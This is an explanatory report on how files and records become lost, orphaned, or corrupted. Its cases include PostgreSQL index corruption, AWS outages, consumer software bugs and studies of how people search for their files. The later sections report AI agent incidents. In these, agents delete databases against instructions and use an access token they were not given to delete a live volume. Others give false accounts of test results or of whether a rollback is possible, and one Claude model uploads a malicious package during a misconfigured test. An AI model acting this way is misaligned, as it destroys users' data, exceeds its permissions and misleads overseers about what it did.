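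The systems regularly read every block and compared it with its checksum, whether or not anyone wanted the file. On average, these sweeps found 49% of the checksum errors on the cheaper class of disk and 73% on the more expensive class. But a sweep couldn't check the notes, because only the file system records which block should be where. The systems therefore found a wrong note only when someone opened the file, so the error could stay hidden for years in an archive that nobody reads.

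### Silent damage to indexes

Databases can also have silent damage, even when every disk works. PostgreSQL keeps an index on a text column in sorted order, and it often takes the sorting rules from the operating system. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Collations*, version 2.28 of glibc, a basic library on most Linux systems, changed the order of many pieces of text in every language setting. In American English, for example, "11" used to sort before "1-1" and now sorts after it.

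An index built before such a change is still sorted by the old rules. When someone searches for a value, the database compares it with a few entries to work out which part of the index to look in. It makes those comparisons by the new rules, so it may look in the wrong part, find nothing and stop, even though the value is in the index.

One user described this after restoring a database on a newer version of Linux. Reading the whole table found the data, but a search through the index returned nothing. Linnakangas (2024), a PostgreSQL developer replying on the project's bug list, suggested that the changed sorting rules might be the cause. GitLab's *Database index corruption caused by a change in postgres collation* describes several customers whose databases gave wrong results after operating system upgrades. It also warns that indexes meant to prevent duplicates may silently fail. The database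 can then accept a second copy of a record that should be unique, which damages the data as well as the index.

Nobody in these cases tried to change an index. GitLab's *Upgrading operating systems for PostgreSQL* recommends a check after upgrading the operating system, moving database files between servers or changing a container image (a ready-made package of software). The PostgreSQL wiki's *Locale data changes* reports a similar problem on Macs, where many sorting rules changed with macOS 11. An administrator could easily give an agent any of these jobs, and the agent could complete it without seeing an error.

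The problem is fairly easy to find once someone suspects it. The PostgreSQL tool amcheck tests whether the entries in an index are in the right order. makandra's *FAQ for When PostgreSQL Indexes Are Corrupted After Locale Changes* gives a query that runs amcheck on a database's indexes and, for indexes that prevent duplicates, also checks that every row of the table appears in the index. REINDEX can then rebuild the damaged indexes, although it can't determine which of two duplicate records is right. According to a reply on the pgsql-general mailing list, PostgreSQL 15 began tracking changes in sorting rules, and version 17 offers its own rules that don't depend on glibc.

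The PostgreSQL index and the ext2 file were both silently wrong, but an index can be checked at any time without preparation, because the table contains everything the index should list. File content has no such reference unless someone stored a checksum or a copy before the damage. Judging from these cases, derived pointers are easier to check after damage than original data is. This doesn't apply to pointers that hold information of their own. If an agent removes three invoices from the hand-filled "disputed" folder, no tool can detect the error from the invoices.

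### From loud failures to silent ones

These cases suggest a rough order for pointer failures, from easiest to hardest to notice. This order is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured it.

| Failure | What someone sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangling | An error message when they use the pointer | Using it once |
| Missing | An error if they ask for the item by name, but often nothing unusual if they browse or search | A comparison with the data or an earlier list |
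| Stale | Real content that is out of date | The target's date or version |
| Misdirected | Real content from the wrong place | A note in the target of what it is |
| Shadowed | The wrong program or version, although the pointer and its target both look correct | Following the name exactly as the computer does |

Missing pointers are hard to classify. A program that can't find a specific file it needs will usually stop with an error. But an empty search result looks the same whether the index is broken or there is nothing to find, so an accountant who searches for unpaid invoices and gets an empty list may assume they have all been paid.

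A misdirected pointer can also be easy to notice if it leads to the wrong kind of thing. If an agent redirected "current" to a folder of photographs, the payment program would probably fail that night. Redirecting it to last year's invoices is more dangerous because they have the right format. NTFS had the same weakness. It detected pointers to the wrong kind of structure but missed pointers redirected from one index to another.

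### When everyone uses the same pointer

When a pointer to the data of thousands of companies fails, the effects are immediate and widespread. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published accounts of two such failures.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017) describes an outage of S3, a service that stores files for other companies. On February 28, 2017, an employee investigating a slow billing system entered a command to remove a few servers. Part of the command was wrong, so it removed many more. Some of those servers ran the index that holds the location of every stored object in the region, and without it S3 couldn't read, list, add or delete anything there.

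AWS had to restart the whole index, which it hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. Reading files worked fully again after three hours and 41 minutes, and adding new ones after four hours and 17 minutes. AWS mentions no lost objects. Other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed, as did outside companies' products. Fortune (2017) reported that Slack had confirmed problems and quoted a user for whom Dropbox, Imgur and Giphy wouldn't load. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the service statuses on its public dashboard because the tool for updating them depended on S3.

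The failure of October 2025 began with a single empty address record. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces it to the automation that keeps the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One program draws up plans that list the current servers, and three copies of another program apply them. The sequence was as follows:

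1. One copy checked that its plan was the newest, then began applying it unusually slowly.
2. Another copy applied a newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, and the address record became empty.

The automation couldn't apply further plans from this state, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The slow copy had checked for changes, but too long before it acted. In the undo experiments described earlier, the check that protected later work ran immediately before the change.

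Programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB failed immediately, but engineers took 50 minutes to identify the address records as the cause. They restored the records two hours and 37 minutes into the outage. Copies of tables in other regions stayed available throughout.

The consequences lasted much longer than the fault. During the outage, the AWS system that manages rented servers had lost track of many machines. When DynamoDB returned, that system tried to re-register them all and became overloaded. Most services were back to normal about 12 hours after the address was repaired, but some customers' data warehouses took until early the next morning. A severity grade based only on how long the pointer was broken would leave out most of this outage.

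A failure of AWS's customer support site supports the idea that a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. The site switched to another region as planned, and it could bypass the system that looks up account details if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid information, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

Damage from a missing registry entry can spread in a similar way. In March 2016, the programmer who wrote left-pad, an 11-line package that adds characters to the start of a piece of text, removed it from npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. Builds began to fail in many projects that depended on it through other packages, often without their developers' knowledge. Another programmer published an equivalent within minutes, but some packages required the exact version that had been removed, so builds kept failing until npm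 restored the original about two and a half hours after the trouble began. Copies of the code survived on many computers throughout, but the builds had lost the registry entry that led to it.

These cases are well known because they were so large, so they can't show that broken pointers usually affect many people. Most broken pointers affect one person or nobody. Damaged data can also affect many people, since a wrong price in a list that every shop reads would affect every shop. But a directory, index or address record often leads to many items, and when it fails, all of them become harder or impossible to access. To estimate how far the damage from an agent's mistake spreads, a grader would have to ask what depended on the data or pointer the agent changed.

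### Do agents notice what they have damaged?

An agent that causes damage is also the first that could report it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%.

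Users did better. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% not at all. These figures probably overstate how often users notice damage, because people rarely write a public report about damage they haven't noticed. Quiet pointer damage would be especially likely to go unreported.

To test detection directly, the researchers also designed 11 tasks in which an agent had to run a routine command, such as a code formatter or a deployment script, that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read, while others hid the harmful step behind several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program. Each project had between 10 and 41 lines of code, to make unexpected changes easier to notice.

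Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, failed ten of the 11 tasks under ordinary conditions. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before going ahead. GitHub's Copilot also failed ten. Google's Gemini failed nine and didn't manage to run the command in the other two. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission to run each command outside its protected environment but didn't mention the hidden effects, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

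The researchers then gave Claude Code their own file system, YoloFS. After every command, it shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and lets the agent return to an earlier state. Without any added instruction to look for harm, Claude Code now noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. For example, after one command that was supposed to check code for errors, it saw that two files had disappeared, judged this unusual and restored them.

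In the remaining three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The other two reset configuration files, and the agent judged that the new contents were what the command should have produced. YoloFS holds changes back until the user approves them, so the user could still have rejected these.

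The result comes from 11 tasks and one agent from early 2026, so it demonstrates the problem more than it measures it, and newer models may notice more. Still, it suggests that much of the problem was missing information, because the same agent with the same instructions went from one safe outcome to eight corrections once it could see what had changed.

The tasks mostly tested damage to data, and a list of changed files might be less useful for detecting damage to pointers. The list shows when a script deletes a README file. But if the script redirects a link named "current" to last year's invoices, the list shows only that one link changed, which could also happen in a routine tidy-up. Claude Code accepted damage when it looked like a normal part of the job, and many wrong pointers would look that way. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment would be easy to adapt. The file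 system would have to report both that a link changed and where it now leads.

Changes outside the file system would not appear in such a list. An agent that edits an address record through a website, or upgrades the operating system under a database, could leave every listed file looking right.

### When the agent tries again

An agent that notices a failure may make things worse by trying to fix it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that act in apps by writing and running short blocks of code. A block might add a product to a shopping cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect, but the agent sees only an error message. It often rewrites the block and runs it again from the beginning.

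The researchers used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They sampled 200 blocks that had failed after at least one attempted change, replayed them, and compared the apps' databases before the failure, just after it, and at the end of the run. In 143 cases, they could confirm that the block had taken partial effect and judge what followed. What the agent did next caused harm in 30 of these. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate of harm at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

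Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an action that had already happened, such as placing an order. Four destroyed existing data, for instance by emptying a cart that the user had filled. Six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the harm remained at the end of the run.

The rate is weak evidence about current agents in real workplaces, because almost all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app and only nine of the 200 sampled blocks came from models released in 2026. Trofimov and Novikov also note that an agent might have ordered the wrong product even if nothing had failed. The study doesn't separate damage to data from damage to pointers, though the same thing could easily happen to pointers. Suppose an agent runs a script to add "2026-" to the names of 1,000 invoices, and the script stops after 600. If the agent runs it again from the start,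 those 600 invoices will have the prefix twice, and any program that looks for them by name will fail.

NTFS and these agents both acted on false assumptions about what had failed. NTFS treated a wrong pointer as correct and overwrote its target, while the agents often repeated steps that had already worked. Checking the current state before the repair would have helped in both cases.

Trofimov and Novikov tried a rule that raised an alarm when an agent repeated a call that had already succeeded. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because an agent can make a harmful deletion or place a wrong order without repeating a call. They recommend comparing the final state of the apps with what the user asked for. For pointers, the comparison would also have to check where each one leads, since a list of files could be complete and correct while a pointer named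 "current" still opened last year's folder.

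## What do people think has happened when their files go missing?

People whose files go missing rarely have access to checksums or file-system records. They usually see only an empty folder or a failed search, which looks the same whether the files are orphaned or destroyed. Faults in consumer software from Microsoft, Google and Apple show what people conclude when this happens. None of these faults involved an AI agent, but an agent could cause the same symptoms.

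### An empty desktop in Windows

In February 2020, some people who installed a routine Windows 10 update signed in to an empty desktop. According to OnMSFT's *How to fix “logged in with a temporary profile” errors*, their files were missing, their settings were back to the defaults, and they might see a message that Windows had logged them in with a temporary profile. A profile is the folder that holds a user's desktop, documents and settings.

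BetaNews' *Windows 10 users are losing user profiles and desktop files* (2020) repeated the news site BleepingComputer's explanation that the update had loaded a temporary profile and that the original folder was still on the disk under a new name ending in ".000" or ".bak". This was pointer damage, because Windows showed people the wrong folder while their own files survived.

Many people thought their files were gone for good. In a forum post titled *Windows 10 KB4532693 Update Bug Hides User Data, Loads Wrong Profile*, the repair technician Galdorf described at least six cases, including customers who believed they had lost everything. One customer may really have lost everything, because a search of the whole disk found neither the profile nor a renamed copy. Windows Latest (2020) quoted users who said the update had erased all their data, but warned that its article relied entirely on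 user reports. We can't tell from these reports how many people actually lost files.

People trying to recover from the problem could permanently lose files that had only been missing. One user quoted by Windows Latest removed the update, found that the laptop wouldn't start properly, and reset it to factory settings with the option to keep personal files. The user said the reset erased everything. The files may have survived until then, but a single angry comment isn't enough to establish that. AskWoody's *Patch Lady* warned that Windows would delete anything created in the temporary profile when the user signed out, so a person who gave up on the old files and started again could lose the new ones too.

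Microsoft gave users little explanation. Its support staff confirmed to Windows Latest that people could recover their data by copying it to a new profile. But *February 11, 2020—KB4532693* (2020), Microsoft's official page for the update, lists only one known issue, which concerns server software. Anyone who checked that page would have found no reason to think their files were intact.

### Missing files in Google Drive

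In November 2023, users of Google Drive's desktop program, which copies files between a computer and Google's servers, complained that months of files had disappeared. In a statement reproduced in Keio University's *About Google Drive Issue (Nov., 28)* (2023), Google said that the fault affected a "small subset" of people using version 84, and that it affected only changes on their computers that had not yet reached the servers.

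In December, Google released a new version with a recovery tool. HotHardware's *Phew! Google Rolls Out A Fix To Restore Missing Drive Files* explains that users had to hold Shift while clicking the settings icon to find it. The tool then reported either that recovery had started or that it had found no backups.

Google's release notes describe the fault as trouble "accessing" local files, which suggests that the files still existed but the program could no longer find them. The recovery tool fits that account, but neither the statement nor the release notes explain what had broken. AppleInsider pointed out that Google's account didn't match the complaints, unless the users who complained had gone months without copying their files to the servers. Some of them may have been mistaken about what was missing, or Google's account may have been incomplete.

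As in the Windows case, a natural response could make the problem worse. Android Central's *Google issues fix for missing Drive files, here's how to restore them* reported that files might stay missing for people who had signed out of the program or changed its data folder. Signing out and back in is one of the first things many people try when a program misbehaves.

### Deleted photos that came back

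The third case is the reverse. People had deleted their data on purpose, and it survived without their knowledge. The National (2024) reported that after Apple released iOS 17.5 for iPhones on May 13, 2024, users found photos in their libraries that they had deleted, some from as far back as 2010.

Apple's *About iOS 17 Updates* says "database corruption" caused deleted photos to reappear, and calls the problem rare. Apple told 9to5Mac (2024) that a corrupt database entry had left some deleted photos on the device, and that backups or transfers could then carry them from an old phone to a new one. Apple said its online photo service did not cause the problem. It also rejected a Reddit user's claim that old photos had reappeared on an iPad the user had erased and sold.

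*Inside the iOS bug that made deleted photos reappear* (Salingue, 2024) compared the code of iOS 17.5 with that of the corrected version, 17.5.1. In the main photo library software, only 19 of about 65,000 functions differed, and only one difference mattered. iOS 17.5 had a step that searched the phone's storage for photos and added them to the library, and 17.5.1 removed it. The reappearing photos had therefore been orphaned data, and iOS 17.5 had given them a pointer again. Salingue couldn't tell from the code why they were still in storage.

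The fix stopped the search, but Salingue found nothing in it that would erase the leftover files. Users had to manually delete the photos that had reappeared. Any that hadn't reappeared probably stayed on the phone, still hidden.

This case suggests that damage isn't always milder when the data survives. Someone who deletes a private photo wants the content gone, and removing only the pointer leaves it in place. An agent could make the same mistake if a company asked it to erase a former customer's records and it removed only the index entries for them. Anyone who then searched the index for the customer would find nothing and wouldn't notice the mistake.

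### How people search for files that are still there

People also fail to find files when nothing has broken. Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010), in *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, interviewed 18 parents who looked after their family's digital photos. Away from the computer, the parents named important family events that they had photographed more than a year earlier. The interviewer then asked them to find pictures of these events, and sometimes of other common events such as a first day at school. They could search for as long as they liked before giving up.

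The parents failed in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. On average, they spent nearly four minutes on a failed search and about two and a half on a successful one. In 21 of the failures, they still believed the picture was on their computer or on a CD. In the other seven, they changed their minds during the search and decided they must have used a film camera.

In those seven cases, the failed search changed what people believed about the past. The researchers didn't check whether the pictures existed, so these people may have been right. But if they were wrong, they had stopped looking for files they still owned. Someone whose files an agent has orphaned could do the same and never report a loss.

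Failing to find pictures upset the parents. One said, "I am full of despair", and thought it would be easier to give up on seeing them. Another felt like a student who had failed a test. The interviewers thought it would be unethical to leave the parents feeling like that, so they reassured them that the problem was common. The parents most often blamed the number of pictures they had to search, and some blamed their own poor organisation.

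The study also shows how much people rely on their own memory of where things are. One parent said of photo software, "the only organization I remember is the one I create". An agent that sorts a family's photos into new folders may make them harder for the family to find, even if every file is intact and every link works. A check for damaged pointers would miss this problem. The study didn't test whether this happens, and its sample of 18 professionals from one age group is too small to give a general failure rate.

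A later replication, *It's too much for us to handle* (2023), found that smartphones had made collections larger. For pictures in computer folders, the average failure rate rose from 43% in the original study to 71%. (The 43% is probably an average across participants, whereas 39% is the share of all tasks that failed.) In smartphone apps, which offer timelines, search and face recognition, the rate was 29%. These differences offset each other, so the overall failure rate did not change significantly.

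Much of what makes the phone apps work better is derived data, such as a search index or a grouping by face. If this data were lost, it could be rebuilt, but until then people with thousands of photos might do about as badly as those searching through folders. This is an inference from the two failure rates, since nobody in the study lost an index.

### When does unavailable data count as lost?

*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, argues that users usually can't distinguish between lost data, corrupted data and data that has been unavailable for a long time. If a display fault in Gmail shows an empty mailbox for too long, people may conclude that their email is gone, even though every message survives. Google suggests 24 hours as a starting point for "too long" and judges that a four-day Gmail incident in 2011 may have lasted too long.

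Its main example is another email provider, whose users lost access to their accounts for over a week. The users found temporary ways to keep working, expecting to return. Then the provider announced that their old messages and contacts were gone for good, and many moved elsewhere. Several days later, it announced that it could recover everything. Google concludes that, for users, data without regular access is "effectively the same as having no data at all".

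That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The people who got their old messages back were better off than if the messages had been destroyed, even if they had already moved to another provider. A family that recovers its photos after a month has lost a month's access to them, rather than the photos themselves. The argument comes from the experience of a company that runs large services, and the chapter doesn't report any measurements of how users feel.

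Google's comparison of uptime and data integrity targets also suggests that people tolerate short interruptions much better than damaged content. A service that is available 99.99% of the time is down for about an hour a year, which few users would mind. But if 99.99% of the bytes in a two-gigabyte file are correct, up to 200 kilobytes are garbled, which may make a program or database unusable. A broken pointer that someone repairs within an hour should therefore usually count as much less serious than corrupted data, though the gap narrows as the outage goes on.

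Some pointer damage never reaches users. Google Drive regularly checks that the contents of files match the listings in folders, and it repairs mismatches automatically. In 2013, these repairs let engineers wait until after the weekend to deal with a fault that could otherwise have become an emergency over disappearing files.

### Why it helps to know which kind it is

The two kinds of damage may feel the same at first, but they call for different responses. It makes sense for the accountant to leave the computer alone and look for the invoices if they are orphaned, and to start replacing them if they are destroyed.

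Suppose recreating the invoices would take three days, finding out whether they still exist would take one day, and a day of waiting is as bad as a day of work. Waiting first takes one day, plus three more if the invoices are gone, so the expected total is 1 + 3(1 − p) days, where p is the chance that they survive. This is less than the three days needed to recreate them immediately if p is more than one third.

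An accountant who wrongly thinks the invoices are gone may waste three days, or stop looking until the retention window closes. One who wrongly thinks they are only hidden may put off asking customers for copies. A clear and correct explanation can therefore reduce the harm before anyone repairs anything. It would have helped the Windows users in particular, because many of their files were in a renamed folder. The agent may not be a reliable source for this explanation, since its statements about what can be recovered may be false.

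### Which repairs people prefer

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people want an agent to respond after it has caused harm. A language model wrote the scenarios and possible recovery plans. In the main study, 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They scored each plan from one to five on eight qualities and chose which of the two they would want the agent to carry out.

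People favoured plans they rated as fast and closely focused on the problem. With the other scores held constant, an extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and an extra point for focus raised them by about 28%. An extra point for thoroughness lowered the odds by about 27%. The remaining qualities, including avoiding new harm and preventing a repeat, had no clear effect. The paper concludes that people accept less attention to the long term in return for speed, but its estimate for long-term prevention was too close to zero to support the claim about the long term.

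Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect). If people chose each plan about half the time, they agreed on roughly 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues see the disagreement as a real difference in values. It could also reflect hurried or confused answers, since the raters were paid to read about unfamiliar technical situations.

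The judgments still contained some useful information. The researchers trained a small model on them and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans. Other people compared these recoveries with those of the same agent without the model, and preferred the ones chosen with the model an estimated 67% of the time. Some of that gain may have come from having ten plans to choose from, because a method that used a written list of criteria instead of the trained model reached 61%.

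The study asked people to judge repairs, not how bad the original mistake was, and it didn't compare pointer damage with data damage. All the raters were graduates in the United States with programming skills, who might understand a broken link better than most users. Still, the preference for quick, focused repairs may be a drawback when a pointer is damaged. Pointing the "current" link back to this year's folder is quick and focused. A more thorough repair would also look for invoices that staff had saved in the wrong folder, but people might prefer the quick repair until they noticed that invoices were missing.

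### An experiment that would separate the two

To test whether people judge the two kinds of damage differently, researchers could give participants a folder of their own work and have an agent make the files disappear. Half the participants would have their files orphaned. The other half's files would appear to be destroyed, but the researchers would secretly keep a copy. Everyone would see the same empty folder. The researchers would tell some people in each half which kind of damage had occurred and give the others no explanation.

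Participants would rate the severity of the mistake after an hour, a day and a week, and again after learning what had happened to their files. The researchers would also record whether they waited, searched or started the work again. If Google's argument is right, the ratings of people who knew their files were intact should approach those of people who thought theirs were destroyed as the days passed. A large gap after a week would mean that the prospect of getting the files back matters to people even while they can't use them.

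## What did agents damage in the known incidents, and what was recovered?

In the most famous incidents of AI agents deleting databases, the owners feared for hours or days that their data was gone, and then got it back. Most people who lost files on their own computers did not get them all back. The best evidence comes from the people affected, but some of them wrote before they knew the outcome, and news stories and incident databases sometimes repeat these early accounts without adding what happened later.

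### Replit's "impossible" rollback

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. On July 18, he wrote on X that the agent had deleted his entire database. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025) reproduces the post. According to Fortune, the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

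The agent blamed the command "npm run db:push", which changes a database's structure to match a description in the code. 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it had run the command because the database already appeared empty, and had thought this was safe because the tool reported "No changes detected". This doesn't fully fit with blaming the command, because if the database was already empty, something had gone wrong before the command ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so this was data damage, but the exact step that caused it is uncertain.

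Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95. It also said that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote on July 19 that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's own quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, lists database changes among the things a rollback undoes.

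Analytics India Magazine wrongly reported that there was no way to reverse the deletion. Its article covers Masad's response of July 20, so it must have appeared after Lemkin announced the recovery. Reports disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a report that credits Replit. Lemkin's posts fit both accounts, since he used a feature that Replit had built.

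### How a missing folder destroyed files

Later that month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, and asked it to move the files in a project folder into a new folder. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to July 21, 2025, and links to Gupta's report and a transcript. The damage built up in steps:

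1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
2. It moved the first file to the new folder's path. No folder had that name, so Windows used it as a new name for the file.
3. It moved the second file to the same path. The second file took over the name and replaced the first.
4. It did the same with each remaining file, until only the last one was left.
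5. It listed the original folder, found it empty, and took this as a sign that the move had worked.

The first move gave the file an odd name but did no lasting harm, since the content was intact and anyone could have renamed it. The loss began with the second move, which gave another file the same name. If the folder had held only one file, the same false belief would have caused only pointer damage.

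This sequence follows the AI Incident Database's summary, in which the moves overwrote all but one file. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that moving a file to the missing folder deleted it, but that wouldn't explain why one survived. Gupta's own analysis also needs some caution, because a commenter in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, quotes Gupta as having "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and as having written the analysis with AI help.

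The mechanism is clearer in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the support forum of Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent. A Mac user asked the agent to rename hundreds of images. The agent wrote a script for one command-line program, bash, but ran it in another, zsh, where the variable meant to hold the distinctive part of each name was empty. Every image therefore got the same new name. A folder can't hold two files with the same name, so each image overwrote the previous one, and a task that should have changed only pointers destroyed the data in all but one of about 883 images.

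A Cursor employee replied that the original blocks might still be on the disk. The employee put the odds of recovery at "medium" and advised the user to stop writing to the disk. The user had already looked for local snapshots and found none. Neither this account nor Gupta's mentions anyone getting the files back.

### From one folder to a whole drive

A wrong path can also make a command delete far more than intended. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, another Cursor user asked the agent to move a project from the C: drive to the D: drive. The move worked, but the agent then tried, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind. It got the quotation marks wrong, which turned the command into one that deletes everything on C:. About 200 gigabytes disappeared within minutes, and the user had to reinstall Windows. The project was already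 on D:, so the lost files had nothing to do with the task.

A user of Antigravity, a Google coding agent, describes a similar deletion in *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*. Each of these reports comes from a single user, who also diagnosed what went wrong.

In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt describes how Gemini CLI deleted a .git folder while trying to repair a project. That folder normally holds the project's saved versions and branch names, so deleting it removes both data and pointers. The loss wasn't permanent because the user's file system, ZFS, had kept snapshots.

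### The right list at the wrong time

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers, networks and databases from a written description.

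Terraform keeps track of what it has already set up in a state file, which pairs each item in the description with the identifier of the real resource. A state file is therefore a list of pointers. When Terraform plans a change, it compares the description with this list and creates whatever seems to be missing. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything the list points to.

Grigorev had recently changed laptops. He thought the state file was stored online, but it was still on the old laptop. Without the file, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build a second copy. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the plan listed about a hundred items when he expected five or six. He stopped the build partway and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

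Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop as an archive. The agent unpacked it without his noticing, and this replaced the short list of duplicates with the full list of the live platform's resources. The agent then had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time and proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner method. Grigorev let it go ahead, and the command deleted the live database, the network and the servers.

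By the time of the deletion, Terraform had an accurate list of the live platform. The error was to assume that the list still contained only the duplicates. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake that left the software unable to distinguish what was real, but that mistake explains only the duplicates.

The automatic backups disappeared as well, because AWS removes them along with the database. Grigorev could see a log entry for a backup made at 2 a.m. that day, but clicking on it opened nothing. At about half past midnight, AWS support told him they could see a snapshot that he couldn't. They made it visible in his account 24 hours after the deletion, and he used it to create a new database, in which one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

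Judging by what Grigorev saw, the snapshot had been orphaned data from his side, though AWS's internal records may have been more complicated. It was about 21 hours old when the database disappeared, so it couldn't have included homework submitted after it was taken. Grigorev calls the restoration full and mentions no missing work. The recovery left him with a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill.

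### PocketOS and the backups that looked deleted

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its live database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, written about 30 hours later. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a "volumeDelete" request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The request deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

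The backups seemed to have gone too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the most recent copy Crane could find, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of them. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

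On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Abdelwahab also says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. If so, part of what Crane took for data damage was pointer damage. Railway's statements mention both kinds of backup but don't make clear which one it used.

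Reports of how long the recovery took differ because they count from different points. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper counted the 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole episode took two days. However, Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. Most of the delay seems to have come before the right people began the recovery.

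It is also unclear what happened to the records that rental companies created in the three-month-old copy over the weekend. As in the undo experiments, someone would have had to merge them into the restored database.

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that both kinds of deletion can now be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. The same request would now start as pointer damage and become data damage only if nobody undid it within 48 hours.

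### A harmful entry in a public registry

An agent can also do harm by adding a pointer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

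The upload was dangerous because it added a working entry to the repository that led to harmful code, and anyone who installed the package would have received that code. A grader who looked only for deleted data or broken pointers would miss this harm. Removing such an entry prevents new installations, but it doesn't remove copies already installed.

### Did pointer errors lead to the data damage?

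In five of these cases, an agent destroyed data after a mistake involving a path, a name or a list. In the Gemini CLI, bulk rename and deleted C: drive cases, the command contained a path or name that pointed to the wrong place. Grigorev's state file and PocketOS's volume identifier were correct, but the agents made false assumptions about what these referred to. The evidence for PocketOS is weaker because it comes from the agent's own explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

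Most accidental deletions involve a wrong target, but this is partly a matter of definition. The tasks are more informative, because none of the five required deleting anything valuable. The agents had to move files, rename files, move a project, clear up duplicates, and continue routine work after a login problem. A rule that treated moving and renaming as safe because they change only pointers would have missed three of the five.

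Checking the target right before running the command would probably have prevented all five incidents. For a bulk rename, this means confirming that the new names are all different. For "terraform destroy", it means reading the list of what the command will delete, which Grigorev now does himself every time.

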